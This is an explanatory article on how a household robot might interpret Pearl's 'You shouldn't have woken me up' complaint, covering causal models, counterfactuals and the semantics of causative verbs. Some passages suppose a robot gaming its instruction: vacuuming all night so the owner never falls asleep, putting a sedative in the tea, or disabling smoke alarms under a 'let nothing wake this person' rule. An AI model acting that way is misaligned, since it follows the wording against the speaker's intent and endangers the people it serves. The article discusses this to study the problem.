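# Underspecified instructions to robots and the causal knowledge needed to interpret them

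## The example and the causal terms needed to analyse it

The words of an underspecified instruction fit several courses of action, only some of which the speaker would accept. Most everyday instructions are like this, and they work because the listener knows a good deal about what the speaker wants and how the world works. A robot may lack that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether it should come from an explicit model of causes and effects, inference about what the speaker wants, a precisely stated objective, or what a large model has learned in training.

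*The Book of Why* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie, gives a two-paragraph example of an underspecified instruction to a robot in its final chapter, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*. Pearl, who narrates the book, imagines that his house robot starts vacuuming while he is still asleep. He tells it, "You shouldn't have woken me up." He wants the robot to understand that the vacuuming was at fault, but not to conclude that it must never vacuum the upstairs again. A person would easily understand this, knowing that vacuum cleaners make noise, that noise wakes people and that some people dislike being woken. Pearl adds qualifications that nobody should have to spell out. The complaint applies to vacuuming anywhere in the house, including downstairs, but not when he is awake or out, or when the vacuum cleaner has a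 silencer.

The passage follows a discussion of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Pearl concedes that such systems work although their programmers cannot explain how. He objects that people could not hold a meaningful conversation with a robot built that way, and he uses the vacuum cleaner to illustrate this. He does not describe a robot that handles the complaint correctly or an experiment in which one failed. Robert Ness, a researcher at Microsoft Research, recalled in SuperDataScience's *Causal AI, with Dr. Robert Usazuwa Ness* that this "very short" snippet helped prompt him to write his own book, because he wanted to know what came next.

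### Four rules the robot might learn

Suppose the robot was vacuuming upstairs, in its normal mode, some time before dawn. After the complaint it might adopt any of four rules:

- The upstairs rule: never vacuum upstairs.
- The night rule: never vacuum at night.
- The noise rule: make no loud noise near a sleeper.
- The guardian rule: let nothing wake this person.

Any of them would have prevented the incident, so the robot cannot choose between them based on the incident alone. They differ in other situations.

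| Situation | Upstairs rule | Night rule | Noise rule | Guardian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vacuuming upstairs during the speaker's afternoon nap | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Normal vacuuming upstairs at night, house empty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Quiet vacuuming upstairs at night, speaker asleep | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Normal vacuuming upstairs by day, a guest asleep there, speaker out | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
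| A bin lorry approaches at dawn, speaker asleep, robot idle | No duty | No duty | No duty | Robot must prevent the noise |

The upstairs rule is the misreading that Pearl warns against. Under the night rule, the robot uses the time of day to judge whether people are asleep, which works only while everybody keeps regular hours. The guardian rule would have the robot disable alarm clocks and perhaps smoke alarms, although it may look like the most considerate of the four. Pearl's own exceptions fit the noise rule best, but even that rule is not quite what a sensible person would want, because a robot that followed it exactly would stay silent if the house caught fire.

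### Why Pearl wants robots to understand causal talk

In a podcast interview, Mindscape's *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, Pearl explained that he studies how people think about causes, whatever role causes play in physics, so that a robot can communicate with people naturally. People instruct and blame one another in causal terms. In *AI Can't Reason Why*, a newspaper essay published alongside the book, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) argued that a machine cannot discuss responsibility or improve its own conduct unless it can imagine alternatives to what it did.

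Pearl (2012) argued in his Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*, that engineers need robots that understand what went wrong in the laboratory or the kitchen, and that people must be able to teach robots what they do not work out for themselves. Chaining "if" statements together is not enough. Suppose a machine has one rule that infers rain from wet grass and another that predicts wet grass whenever somebody breaks a certain bottle. If it chains the two rules, it concludes that breaking the bottle means it rained.

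To make the requirement testable, Pearl proposed what he calls a mini-Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a computer could count as thinking if a person conversing with it in writing could not tell it from a human being. In Pearl's reduced version somebody encodes a simple story for the machine and then asks it causal questions that a person could answer. As Pearl and Mackenzie explain, the test is "mini" because it leaves out vision and natural language, and because the machine does not have to learn the story from its own experience. The story in the lecture concerns a pavement, which may be wet and slippery because of rain or a sprinkler, depending on the season. If we see that the sprinkler is off, is rain more likely? (On a slippery pavement, yes.) If we turn the sprinkler on, does rain become less likely? (No.) The sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet; would it be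 wet if the sprinkler had been off? (Probably not, since a running sprinkler suggests a dry season.)

One objection is that a machine could pass the test by looking up stored answers, without understanding anything. This is a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Pearl and Mackenzie reply that the list of answers would be far too long, since ten true-or-false variables already allow roughly 30 million questions. Their reply rules out a lookup table, but whether it also shows that the machine must contain a causal model is disputed.

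The mini-Turing test is also easier than the household robot's situation in two ways. First, it deals mainly with how a robot should process causal information that its programmer supplies. *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2002) has the same focus and separates this question from how the robot should acquire the information. Second, the test leaves out language, so a robot could answer every causal question about vacuuming correctly and still not know which of those questions its owner's complaint raises.

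### A model with seven variables

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for how its value depends on its direct causes. A variable whose causes lie outside the model is given a value, or a probability if the value is unknown. The technical term is "structural causal model", which *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes as directed functional relationships between variables, together with "exogenous" noise from outside the model.

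Seven variables are enough for the vacuum story. Each is either true (1) or false (0).

- V: the robot vacuums.
- U: it is upstairs.
- Q: it is in quiet mode.
- S: the person is asleep.
- O: there is another noise, such as a bin lorry.
- N: there is loud noise from the vacuum cleaner at the bedside.
- W: noise wakes the person.

The first five take their values from outside the model. The other two have rules:

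N = V and U and not Q

W = S and (N or O)

The vacuum cleaner is loud at the bedside exactly when the robot vacuums upstairs in its normal mode, and the person wakes exactly when they are asleep and at least one of the two noises occurs.

The equals sign here works like assignment in a computer program, not like equality in algebra. The causes on the right determine the value on the left, so swapping the sides changes the meaning. Pearl says that the variable on the left "listens to" those on the right. A barometer, for example, responds to atmospheric pressure, but a robot that knew only that the two are correlated might try to prevent tomorrow's rain by moving the needle. Pearl and Mackenzie also describe each arrow in a causal diagram as a claim about a hypothetical experiment. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing only the first would change the probability of the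 second.

The model omits a lot, including the time of day, so it cannot express the night rule. It ends at the waking, one step before the unhappiness that Pearl includes in his own chain. It also assumes that noise from downstairs does not reach the bedroom. Pearl evidently assumes that it does, since he wants the complaint to cover vacuuming downstairs too. Modelling his version requires changing N = V and U and not Q to N = V and not Q, while the rule for W stays the same. Which vacuuming the complaint covers therefore depends partly on how sound travels through the building, which the speaker did not mention.

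Even this small model supports Pearl's point about lookup tables. Any of the seven variables can be the outcome, and each of the other six can be left out of the question, seen to be true, seen to be false, made true or made false. That gives 7 × 5⁶, or 109,375, possible questions, and two rules plus some probabilities for the outside variables are enough to answer them.

### Seeing, intervening and asking what would have happened

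Pearl and Mackenzie sort causal questions into three levels, which they call the ladder of causation. The lowest level is seeing. If the robot's microphone detects N = 1, the robot can reason backwards through the rule for N and conclude that V = 1, U = 1 and Q = 0. It can also reason forwards and conclude that W = 1 if the person is asleep.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual causes. If a visitor plays a recording of the vacuum cleaner next to the bed, we replace the rule for N with N = 1 and leave the rule for W unchanged. A sleeping person still wakes, but we can no longer infer anything about V from the noise, and the robot may well be sitting on its charger. In standard notation, P(W = 1 | N = 1) is the probability of waking given that we observe the noise, and P(W = 1 | do(N = 1)) is the probability given that we make it.

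Pearl and Mackenzie use the example of a firing squad. A court order leads a captain to signal, two soldiers, A and B, fire on the signal, and either shot kills the prisoner. Anyone who sees A fire can infer that B fired too. If A instead fires on his own initiative, the prisoner still dies, but A's shot is no longer evidence that B fired.

Confusing the two kinds of question can badly mislead a robot that learns from its own records. Suppose the person is asleep every morning when the robot might work, a bin lorry comes on Mondays only, and the robot's schedule has it vacuum on Mondays only, always downstairs. In the log, the person wakes on every morning with vacuuming and on no morning without it:

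P(W = 1 | V = 1) = 1 and P(W = 1 | V = 0) = 0

The vacuuming is nevertheless harmless. Downstairs, N is always 0, so W depends on the lorry alone. If somebody overrode the schedule and made the robot vacuum every morning, or never, the person would wake on one morning in seven either way:

P(W = 1 | do(V = 1)) = P(W = 1 | do(V = 0)) = 1/7

Pearl and Mackenzie's newspaper essay describes the opposite mistake. An imaginary pricing program called Charlie finds no correlation between toothpaste prices and sales volume in a drugstore's records, so it raises the price, and sales fall. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so the records contained no data on what would happen when the store changed its price alone.

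A counterfactual, the highest of the three levels, is a claim about what would have happened in the same case had something been different. To evaluate one, we first use what is known about the actual case to fix the outside variables as far as possible, then make the imagined change, and finally recompute everything that depends on it.

On the morning of the complaint, V = 1, U = 1, Q = 0 and W = 1. Since the person woke, S must have been 1. If there was no other noise, then O = 0, and setting V to 0 makes both N and W 0, so the person stays asleep. If a bin lorry had been passing at that moment, O would have been 1 and setting V to 0 would still give W = 1, so the person would have woken anyway. The firing squad example works the same way, because B's bullet would have killed the prisoner even if A had not fired.

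If the robot does not know whether there was another noise, the answer is a probability. Suppose the person is asleep half the time and another noise occurs one time in ten, independently of sleep and of what the robot does. Before the event, the chance that the person will be woken if the robot does not vacuum is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After the event, the robot knows that the person was asleep. It has learned nothing about O, because the vacuuming was enough to wake the person on its own. The chance that the person would have woken without the vacuuming is therefore 0.1. This is higher than the first figure because the counterfactual concerns this particular morning, when the person is known to have been asleep.

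### Orders beforehand and reproaches afterwards

"Don't wake me" at bedtime and "you shouldn't have woken me up" the next morning may express the same wish, but the robot has different work to do in each case.

The order specifies an outcome to avoid, W = 1, and lets the robot choose how to avoid it. Before each possible action, the robot has to consider the interventional question of whether that action would wake the person. It may have to estimate S and O, since it cannot be sure whether the person has fallen asleep yet or whether a lorry is coming. Nothing has gone wrong so far, so the robot has no incident to learn from.

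A reproach refers to a specific incident. Pearl interprets "I should have acted differently" to mean that the agent did one thing with one outcome, and that the outcome would have been better if it had done another. In his second example, a soccer coach tells a player, "You should have passed the ball to Charlie." The coach wants to change what the player does in similar situations from then on. Those situations are too numerous to list, and the coach himself hardly knows them all, so he criticizes one action and relies on the player to work out what made it wrong.

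The woken sleeper doesn't name a better action, unlike the coach or the friends in Khamseh's (2025) university course *Methods for Causal Inference*, who find their chosen bar crowded and say they should have gone to a different one. In the model, any one of three changes would have let the person sleep: not vacuuming (V = 0), vacuuming downstairs (U = 0), or switching to quiet mode (Q = 1). Only quiet mode would also have got the upstairs floor cleaned that morning, but to prefer it for that reason, the robot has to know that somebody still wants the floor clean.

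A reproach can also be evidence that the robot's model is wrong. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) contains a similar dialogue between two robots. One complains that it is too dark, and the other advises pushing the light switch up. When told that the switch is already up, the adviser recommends pushing it down, because a switch that is up in a dark room is probably abnormal. Suppose the vacuuming robot was already in quiet mode when it received the complaint. According to its model, N was 0, so some other noise, such as the bin lorry, must have woken the person and the complaint is mistaken. But quiet mode may instead be louder than the rule for N assumes, and a robot that never doubted its rules would not consider that possibility.

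## What the sentence says and what it leaves unsaid

To use the morning's complaint as guidance for the future, a robot needs a general rule, such as "You shouldn't wake me up." Most of this sentence's meaning comes from "wake," which describes a change and attributes it to the listener, and "shouldn't," which turns the description into a rule. Linguists and philosophers have studied both in detail.

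### Causative verbs

"Wake" is a causative verb, meaning it attributes a change to whoever or whatever caused it. Like "break" and "open", it works with or without an object. "I woke at six" describes only the change, while "the robot woke me at six" also names a cause. Martin and Schäfer's *Causation at the syntax-semantics interface* treats verbs with both uses as the central group of one-word causatives.

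The verb also presupposes that the person was asleep. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. "The robot didn't wake me" still normally suggests that the speaker was sleeping, although the speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "I was already up". The owner therefore doesn't need to mention sleep in the rule.

A sentence that names a cause rules out some explanations that a weaker sentence would allow. Snider and Franke (2024), in *Modeling Uncertainty, Unawareness, and Underspecification among Structural Causal Models*, consider the sentence "If Alex buys a turtle, Charlie will be upset." The purchase might upset Charlie directly, through some intermediate event, or only in combination with another factor. The purchase and Charlie's reaction might also have a common cause. In the same way, "When you vacuum, I wake up"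 is true in the earlier example of the Monday bin lorry, but "You wake me up when you vacuum" is false. A robot that hears the second sentence learns that its owner holds it responsible, which it could not learn from its own log. The owner may be wrong, having been asleep until then.

The verb does not specify how the robot caused the sleeper to wake. The robot might shake the sleeper by the shoulder, vacuum beside the bed, or do nothing while the dog barks in the hall, even though it could have quietened the dog. Linguists call the first case direct causation and contrast it with indirect causation, where something else comes between the person or thing responsible and the change. Vacuuming is close to direct causation, since only sound comes between the robot and the sleeper. In the third case, the dog wakes the sleeper, and most speakers would rather say that the robot let the dog wake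 the sleeper.

Whether the robot is a cause on the third morning depends on one's theory of causation. *Burning facts* contrasts two families of theories. In production theories, a cause passes on a physical quantity such as energy or force. In dependence theories, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Shaking and vacuuming normally count as causes under both. The idle robot passes nothing on, so it is a cause only under a dependence theory, and only if its intervention would have silenced the dog. Ordinary usage gives dependence theories some support. *Cause and Burn* reports on a story in which Professor Smith takes a pen and someone else then has no pen to write an important message. How strongly people agreed that the professor "caused the problem" depended on whether they thought things would have gone differently if the professor had not taken the pen.

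One-word causatives such as "kill" apply in fewer situations than phrases with "cause". *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) retells a 1970 example by the philosopher Jerrold Katz. A gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, the gun fails in a duel, and an outlaw shoots the sheriff dead. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die, but only the outlaw killed him. *Direct causation* (Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2020) describes the general pattern, in which "Sam killed Lee" entails "Sam caused Lee to die" but not the reverse.

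The traditional explanation is that one-word causatives require direct causation. Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal think this explanation has empirical and theoretical problems, and *Time in probabilistic causation* also argues against it. The alternative in *Direct causation* starts from the observation that an outcome usually depends on several conditions that are sufficient only together. On this account, the use of a verb like "kill" depends on the event that completes the set of conditions.

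Suppose the robot opens the bedroom window to air the room, and an hour later a passing lorry wakes the sleeper, who would have stayed asleep had the window been closed. The lorry completed the set, so it woke the sleeper, and the robot is in the gunsmith's position. A robot that took "wake" literally could therefore open the window every morning just before the lorry came without breaking the rule, even though its owner would object.

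### Necessary and sufficient causes

In *Causal necessity, causal sufficiency, and the implications of causative verbs* (published in Glossa in 2020), Lauer and Nadathur (2019) argue that "cause" requires a causally necessary condition and "make" requires a causally sufficient one. They deny that causative verbs share a single core meaning of "bringing about".

They define both notions relative to a background situation, which is a list of facts already settled, and a set of causal laws. Applying the laws to the facts again and again, until nothing new follows, gives what they call the normal causal development of the situation. Then:

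- C is causally sufficient for E if the background alone does not lead to E, but the background together with C does.
- C is causally necessary for E if the background alone does not lead to E, the background together with C can lead to E (perhaps with the help of further facts), and no route leads to E without C.

By default, the background may include only what was settled by the time C happened.

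In one of Lauer and Nadathur's examples, a company restores power to a line that runs through a dry field, and the field burns. Power can start a fire only if the line is down, and nobody knows whether it was. Restoring the power was therefore necessary for the fire but, given what is known, not sufficient. Lauer and Nadathur find it natural to say that restoring the power caused the field to catch fire, but odd to say that it made the field catch fire. If a resident reports seeing the line on the ground the day before, both sentences are acceptable.

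The timing rule explains another contrast. An earthquake damages a lighthouse's foundations, and ten years later record storms bring the lighthouse down. Both the earthquake and the storms caused the collapse, but only the storms made the lighthouse collapse, because when the earthquake struck, it was not yet settled that the storms would come.

A third example is less convincing. Lia takes the bus to work if rain is forecast or if her bicycle is gone. Rain is forecast, and her friend Ava has borrowed the bicycle for training. According to Lauer and Nadathur, Ava's training made Lia take the bus but did not cause her to. But the forecast was enough on its own, so the outcome seems to have been settled before Ava touched the bicycle. If so, the training should not count as sufficient either. They avoid this result only because their procedure leaves the bus undetermined until both the forecast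 and the bicycle have values. Their judgements about these sentences are also their own intuitions, not survey results.

The vacuum model from the previous section illustrates both definitions. If the person is asleep, the robot is upstairs in its normal mode, and there is no other noise, vacuuming is both necessary and sufficient to wake the person. If nobody has decided yet whether the robot will clean upstairs or downstairs, switching it on is necessary but not sufficient. If a lorry is passing anyway, vacuuming is no longer necessary.

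Neither sufficient nor necessary causes give the robot a good rule. A robot that avoided only sufficient causes could switch itself on without checking where it was about to go. A robot that avoided every necessary cause would have had to avoid making the bed the night before, if its owner would otherwise have slept at a friend's house. Lauer and Nadathur analyse "cause" and "make" rather than one-word verbs such as "wake", but the same problem arises for any rule against bringing something about, because somebody has to decide how far back along the causal chain the rule reaches.

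### How people choose between causal expressions

Beller and Gerstenberg tested experimentally how people choose between "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference". They built a computer model that runs three tests on a candidate cause:

- Whether: would the outcome have been different without the candidate?
- How: would a small change to the candidate have changed exactly when or where the outcome happened?
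- Sufficient: would the candidate have been enough if the other possible causes had been absent?

The model defines each expression by a combination of these tests. The household cases below are illustrations and did not feature in the experiments.

| Expression | Tests the candidate must pass | Household case |
|---|---|---|
| Caused | How, and at least one of whether and sufficient | The robot vacuums beside a sound sleeper |
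| Enabled | At least one of whether and sufficient | The robot opens the window and a lorry's noise comes in |
| Affected | At least one of the three | The sleeper is already waking, and the vacuum cleaner speeds this up by a few seconds |
| Made no difference | None | The robot dusts silently while a lorry wakes the sleeper |

Whatever caused an outcome therefore also enabled and affected it. "Caused" is less likely to apply, though it still can, when the candidate was standing still or was not the only thing to touch the object it moved. In the model, speakers prefer the most informative expression that is true.

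The first set of experiments tested whether the meanings overlap in this way. Fifty participants rated sentences such as "The new technology enabled the change", and Beller and Gerstenberg used the ratings to choose ten sentence frames that sounded natural with all three verbs. Another 53 participants rated sentences combining two of the verbs on a scale from 1 to 7. Sentences of the form "X enabled Y, but it didn't cause it" averaged 4.75, while those of the form "X caused Y, but it didn't enable it" averaged only 2.98. This counts against earlier psychological theories in which causing and enabling exclude each other, because under those theories both sentences should be acceptable.

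Another 51 participants rated sentences with "in fact". "X enabled Y, in fact it caused it" averaged 5.28, as the model predicts. But "X caused Y, in fact it enabled it" averaged 4.18, higher than expected for a sentence whose second half adds nothing. Beller and Gerstenberg suggest that repetition bothers people less than contradiction.

In the second experiment, 62 participants watched 30 short animations of colliding balls and picked the expression that best described ball A's role in ball B going through a gate. They strongly favoured "caused" when A struck a stationary B and sent it through, and "enabled" when A knocked a box out of B's path. When A pushed a B that was already heading for the gate, the most common choice was "made no difference", though a substantial minority chose "affected". In another animation, A opened a door by pressing a button that a second ball was about to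 press. Most participants chose "enabled", but about 20% chose "made no difference".

The model's predictions correlated with the participants' choices at 0.90. The correlation fell to 0.75 without the preference for informative expressions, and to 0.68 for a simpler statistical model that also lacked the definitions. When Beller and Gerstenberg fitted the models on half of the animations and tested them on the other half, the median correlations were 0.87, 0.74 and 0.53.

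The third experiment is closer to the robot's position, because participants had to infer what had happened from someone else's description. They saw two animations and one expression, and judged which animation the speaker had seen. Of the 71 recruits, 50 passed the attention checks. When the speaker had said "enabled", participants strongly favoured the animation in which A clears the box away over the one in which A strikes B, although "enabled" is true of both under the model. The full model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.82 and 0.71 for the two reduced models. The model failed badly on one comparison involving "affected". Participants thought the speaker had seen two balls strike B together, while the model predicted that they would favour the push from behind.

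These results suggest that a robot could learn something from its owner's choice of words. "You woke me" points to something the robot did that shaped the waking itself, while "you let me wake up" points to something it failed to prevent. But the experiments used neither one-word causatives nor instructions. The participants also knew which two events were possible and could watch both, whereas a robot that hears a complaint has to come up with the possible events itself.

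### A rule with a condition and exceptions

"You shouldn't wake me up" applies only while the speaker is asleep, although it contains no "if". Philosophers call such a requirement a conditional obligation. In *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, Muskalla (2025) represents such a rule as a pair of a reason and an action. The owner being asleep is a reason for the robot to keep quiet, just as a red traffic light is a reason to stop.

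A reason in this sense counts in favour of an action, but other reasons may outweigh it. If the house is on fire, the robot should wake its owner, whose sleep still matters but whose safety matters far more. The robot should probably also wake the owner if the hospital rings with the news they have been waiting for all week, though for a different reason. The owner wants to be awake for that call, so there is no longer much reason to keep quiet.

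New information can reverse what the robot should do, and then reverse it again. If the owner is asleep, the robot should be quiet. If a smoke alarm then goes off, it should wake them. If it then learns that the alarm is in the flat next door and was set off by burnt toast, it should be quiet after all. An ordinary "if... then" statement in logic doesn't work this way, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when we add more.

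People cope by assuming that things are normal until they notice otherwise. Lauer and Nadathur build the same assumption into their normal causal developments by treating the known facts as all the relevant ones. If the light stays on when the switches say it should be off, we conclude that we have missed something, perhaps a master switch, and not that causation has broken down. A robot could likewise assume that there is no fire unless it detects one, but it would still need to know that a fire would matter.

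The owner cannot list every exception, just as the soccer coach could not list every situation he had in mind. "Should not" also doesn't indicate how urgent a call has to be. A numerical penalty for waking would help, but the owner did not supply one.

### Not waking someone and keeping them asleep

"If I am asleep, do not wake me" restricts what the robot may do, whereas "See to it that I stay asleep" gives it a goal. The second instruction is a stronger version of the guardian rule, which required the robot to let nothing wake its owner. If the owner sleeps well and wakes naturally at eight, the robot has obeyed the first instruction but failed at the second. To keep the owner asleep longer next time, it might black out the windows or put a sedative in the evening tea.

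The first instruction also has a loophole. A robot that vacuums beside the bed all night, so that its owner never falls asleep, does not wake anybody. It follows the words of a conditional rule by making sure the condition never holds, which is clearly not what the speaker meant.

Muskalla's paper helps explain how the two instructions differ. Muskalla asks when a rule for dealing with a bad situation also gives us a reason to prevent that situation. For example, if we have a duty to rescue people from drowning, we also have a duty to stop somebody staggering near a river from falling in. To make this precise, Muskalla adds actions and rules to an ordinary causal model and calls the result a causal normative model.

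The main example is a dam above a village. Structural weakness makes the dam burst, and the flood endangers the villagers. The model starts with the rule that danger to the villagers is a reason to rescue them. From this it derives a second rule, that weakness in the dam is a reason to reinforce it. The derivation is valid if three conditions hold:

1. The earlier event actually causes the later one. The weakness causes the danger.
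2. The preventive action works. Reinforcing the dam prevents the danger.
3. The action in the original rule aims to end the situation that calls for it. Rescuing the villagers ends their danger.

Suppose a self-driving car has the rule that children nearby are a reason to slow down. Without the third condition, the car would also have a reason to keep children from coming near. The third condition prevents this, because slowing down is not meant to make the children go away.

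Like the rule about children, the rule about sleep does not aim to end the situation that triggers it. The owner's being asleep is a reason for the robot to keep quiet, but keeping quiet is not meant to wake the owner. The robot therefore cannot conclude that it should stop its owner from falling asleep, for example by vacuuming all night, or that it should stop lorries. To derive a duty to stop lorries, it would need a different starting rule, such as the parents' rule that if a baby is awake in the middle of the night, they should settle it. That rule does aim to end the situation. If an approaching lorry would wake the baby and closing the window would prevent this, the three conditions give a reason to close the window.

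The same causal model can work for both households. A robot could know everything about vacuum cleaners, windows and lorries and still not know whether its owner wants it to behave like a considerate guest or like the parent of a baby. That information comes from the rule the robot starts with, which Muskalla's method takes as given.

Muskalla calls the third condition "somewhat handwavy", and the formal version checks only whether the action ends the situation, not whether it is meant to. If children happened to run off whenever a car slowed down, the car would pass the test and acquire a reason to keep them away after all. The three conditions are also meant only to be sufficient, so a preventive duty might exist even where one of them fails. The models are deterministic, whereas a real robot would rarely know that a lorry was coming, and Muskalla has not tested the method on a working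 system. Muskalla also leaves open how derived reasons should be weighed against other reasons, so the method does not yet determine what a robot should do about the fire or the telephone call.

### What the robot still has to fill in

The table lists what the robot can learn from the words "You shouldn't wake me up" and what it has to find out in some other way.

| Unstated part | What the words settle | What they leave open |
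|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The rule is addressed to the robot | Whether it also covers a dishwasher that the robot switches on, or a dog that it fails to quieten |
| By what route | The robot must not bring about the waking | Whether noise, light, touch or a window left open would do so in this house |
| When | Only while the speaker is asleep | Whether naps count, and whether the rule lapses at the usual time for getting up |
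| At what cost to other aims | Nothing | Whether to clean later, more quietly or not at all, and how dirty the floor may get |
| With what exceptions | Nothing | Which emergencies and calls justify waking the speaker, and how sure the robot must be that one has occurred |

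## The view that the robot needs a causal model

Many of the gaps in the owner's sentence concern causes and effects, such as which noises reach the bedroom and whether quiet mode would have helped. On the first of the four views, the robot should fill these gaps from an explicit causal model. Pearl, the best-known defender of this view, argues in *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions* that once we want machines to reflect on their actions and learn from mistakes, causal models "move from a luxury to a necessity". He does not think a list of prohibitions could replace them. The AI programs of the 1970s and early 1980s relied on hand-written rules, which programmers had to rewrite whenever an assumption changed slightly.

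### Why records of the past are not enough

Knowing what happened is not enough to predict what would happen if somebody changed something. Pearl illustrated this in his Turing Award lecture with a weight on a spring. The weight X is 1 and the length Y is always twice the weight, which gives the equations X = 1 and Y = 2X. The equations X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1 have the same solution, X = 1 and Y = 2, so both pairs fit the observation, and measuring the same weight on the same spring again would not tell us which pair to use. To predict what happens if we raise the weight to 3, we replace the equation for X with X = 3 and solve again. The first pair gives Y = 6, which is correct for this spring, and the second gives Y = 4.

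Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Ladder of Causation*, make a similar point about a firing squad. A reporter who keeps notes on every execution sees either the whole sequence, from court order to death, or none of it. The reporter cannot tell from the notes what would happen if somebody persuaded one soldier not to fire, because that has never happened. To work it out, the reporter needs to know who acts on whose signal. Similarly, a robot that has only ever vacuumed upstairs, in its normal mode, before dawn cannot tell from its log what would happen if just one of those conditions changed.

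Pearl and Mackenzie also argue that causal knowledge stays valid longer than statistical knowledge. Suppose a safer vaccine replaces an old one and better hygiene makes smallpox rarer. Every probability in a model of vaccination changes, but the causal arrows stay the same, since vaccination still prevents smallpox and can still cause a reaction. Similarly, a new bus route past the bedroom would make other noises (O) more frequent without changing the rule for how noise wakes a sleeper.

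Pearl thinks a robot that can respond to criticism needs not only a model of the house but also a rough causal model of its own software and a memory of how its intentions turned out. If a timer started the vacuum cleaner without checking the bedroom, the robot should change the timer and leave its cleaning routine alone. Pearl also wants the robot to treat its own intentions as evidence. Suppose the software starts the vacuum cleaner only after an hour of silence. The robot's intention to start it is then a sign that the owner is asleep, which the robot can use when considering other actions.

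### The causal skills a household robot would use

Hellström (2021) uses almost the same example as Pearl in *The relevance of causation in robotics*. He describes a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up in the middle of the night as the cause of its owner's waking, on the view that a cause is something that makes a difference. His review sorts robots' causal skills into eight categories, which the table applies to the vacuum story.

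| Hellström's category | Example in the vacuum story |
|---|---|
| Sensory-motor learning | Learning which motor commands turn the wheels |
| Learning how the robot affects the world | Learning that its vacuum cleaner makes noise |
| Learning about the causal world | Learning that noise wakes sleepers |
| Dyadic causal understanding | Recognising the effort behind the owner's movement as they push the robot away |
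| Mind reading | Inferring from the complaint what the owner wants |
| Detached mind reading | Seeing shoes by the door and inferring that the owner has come home |
| Planning | Choosing a time and mode that should let the owner sleep |
| Causal innovation | Asking what would have happened in quiet mode |

Hellström found earlier work on all eight, but very few papers on any except mind reading, and even those rarely mentioned causation explicitly. Researchers had seldom given robots counterfactual reasoning. One indoor cleaning robot in the review used a causal model, which its designers built from people's decisions about how to clean up different kinds of rubbish. The model covered the dirt but not the people in the house, because the robot used it to choose between sweeping, suction, grasping and wiping.

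He suggests two reasons for the neglect. First, most causal theory grew out of work on whole populations, whereas a robot usually deals with one person. A drug that helps every man and harms every woman may have an average effect of zero, and the average sleeper may be an equally poor guide to the robot's owner. Second, causal models need variables such as "asleep", while a robot's sensors measure distances and echoes.

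Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) later made the case for causality in larger models. In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, they argue that robots need world models, which predict how an action will change the environment. They judged the large language and vision models of the time unsuitable because these learned mainly from correlations. In their example, a model shown a sequence of actions involving a cup and a drawer should predict that the cup will break if nobody opens the drawer first, and should ignore the cup's colour. They also cite Richens and Everitt's theorem linking robust behaviour to causal models, which is discussed in a later section.

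Gupta and colleagues would rather test whether a model predicts the consequences of actions correctly than insist on equations like those for N and W. They point out that camera images do not arrive divided into variables, that people often cannot check the assumptions behind a causal analysis, and that each new problem tends to need its own analysis. By their standard, a large network could qualify even if nobody could find a rule for W inside it, though it would be opaque in the way Pearl objected to in AlphaGo.

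Two papers from 2026 show that both versions still have supporters. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* suggests that a robot told to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile may need knowledge of the world that language alone does not supply. The paper says one way to acquire it would be to train a single generative model on several kinds of data. In *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, Kwok, Fernando and colleagues want the model to be explicit and to represent the common ground between robot and human. They argue that a robot's reliability depends on what the people around it expect, so a model of vacuum cleaners and walls would not be enough.

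### Was the vacuuming to blame?

With a causal model, the robot can check the complaint by using the evidence, changing the action and predicting the result, as in the earlier counterfactual calculation. Cannizzaro (2025) calls these steps abduction, action and prediction in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*. If the vacuum cleaner was loud and another noise occurs one time in ten, the person would have woken anyway with probability 0.1 and stayed asleep with probability 0.9.

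The result, 0.9, is called the probability of necessity. It is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. The owner is therefore probably right to blame the robot.

The first step matters more when the robot is unsure how loud it was. Suppose it was in quiet mode, but quiet mode fails one time in five and leaves the motor as loud as usual. The chance that a sleeper wakes is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. Given that the person woke, the probability that there was another noise rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36. The chance that the person would have stayed asleep without the vacuuming falls to about 0.64. The vacuuming is still the more likely cause, but the robot has a reason to check for noise from the street as well as from its motor.

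Cannizzaro's thesis builds this kind of reasoning into robot software. One part covers planning when a factor the robot cannot observe influences both its choices and their results. In the earlier log, for example, both the robot and the bin lorry came on Mondays, so the vacuuming looked harmful when it was not. Cannizzaro claims to be the first to extend online planning, in which the robot plans as it acts, to such cases. Another part helps a robot handle objects under uncertainty, and his team tested it in large-scale simulations and demonstrated it on physical robots. A third uses counterfactuals to explain why a task turned out as it did, which is close to the calculation above.

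Robert Ness, whose interest in causal AI came partly from Pearl's vacuum example, advised on several of these projects. The thesis shows that engineers can build causal reasoning into working parts of a robot. However, its projects concern planning, object handling, explanation, and generated images and game worlds, so they do not test whether a causal model helps a robot understand what someone tells it.

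### From one complaint to new cases

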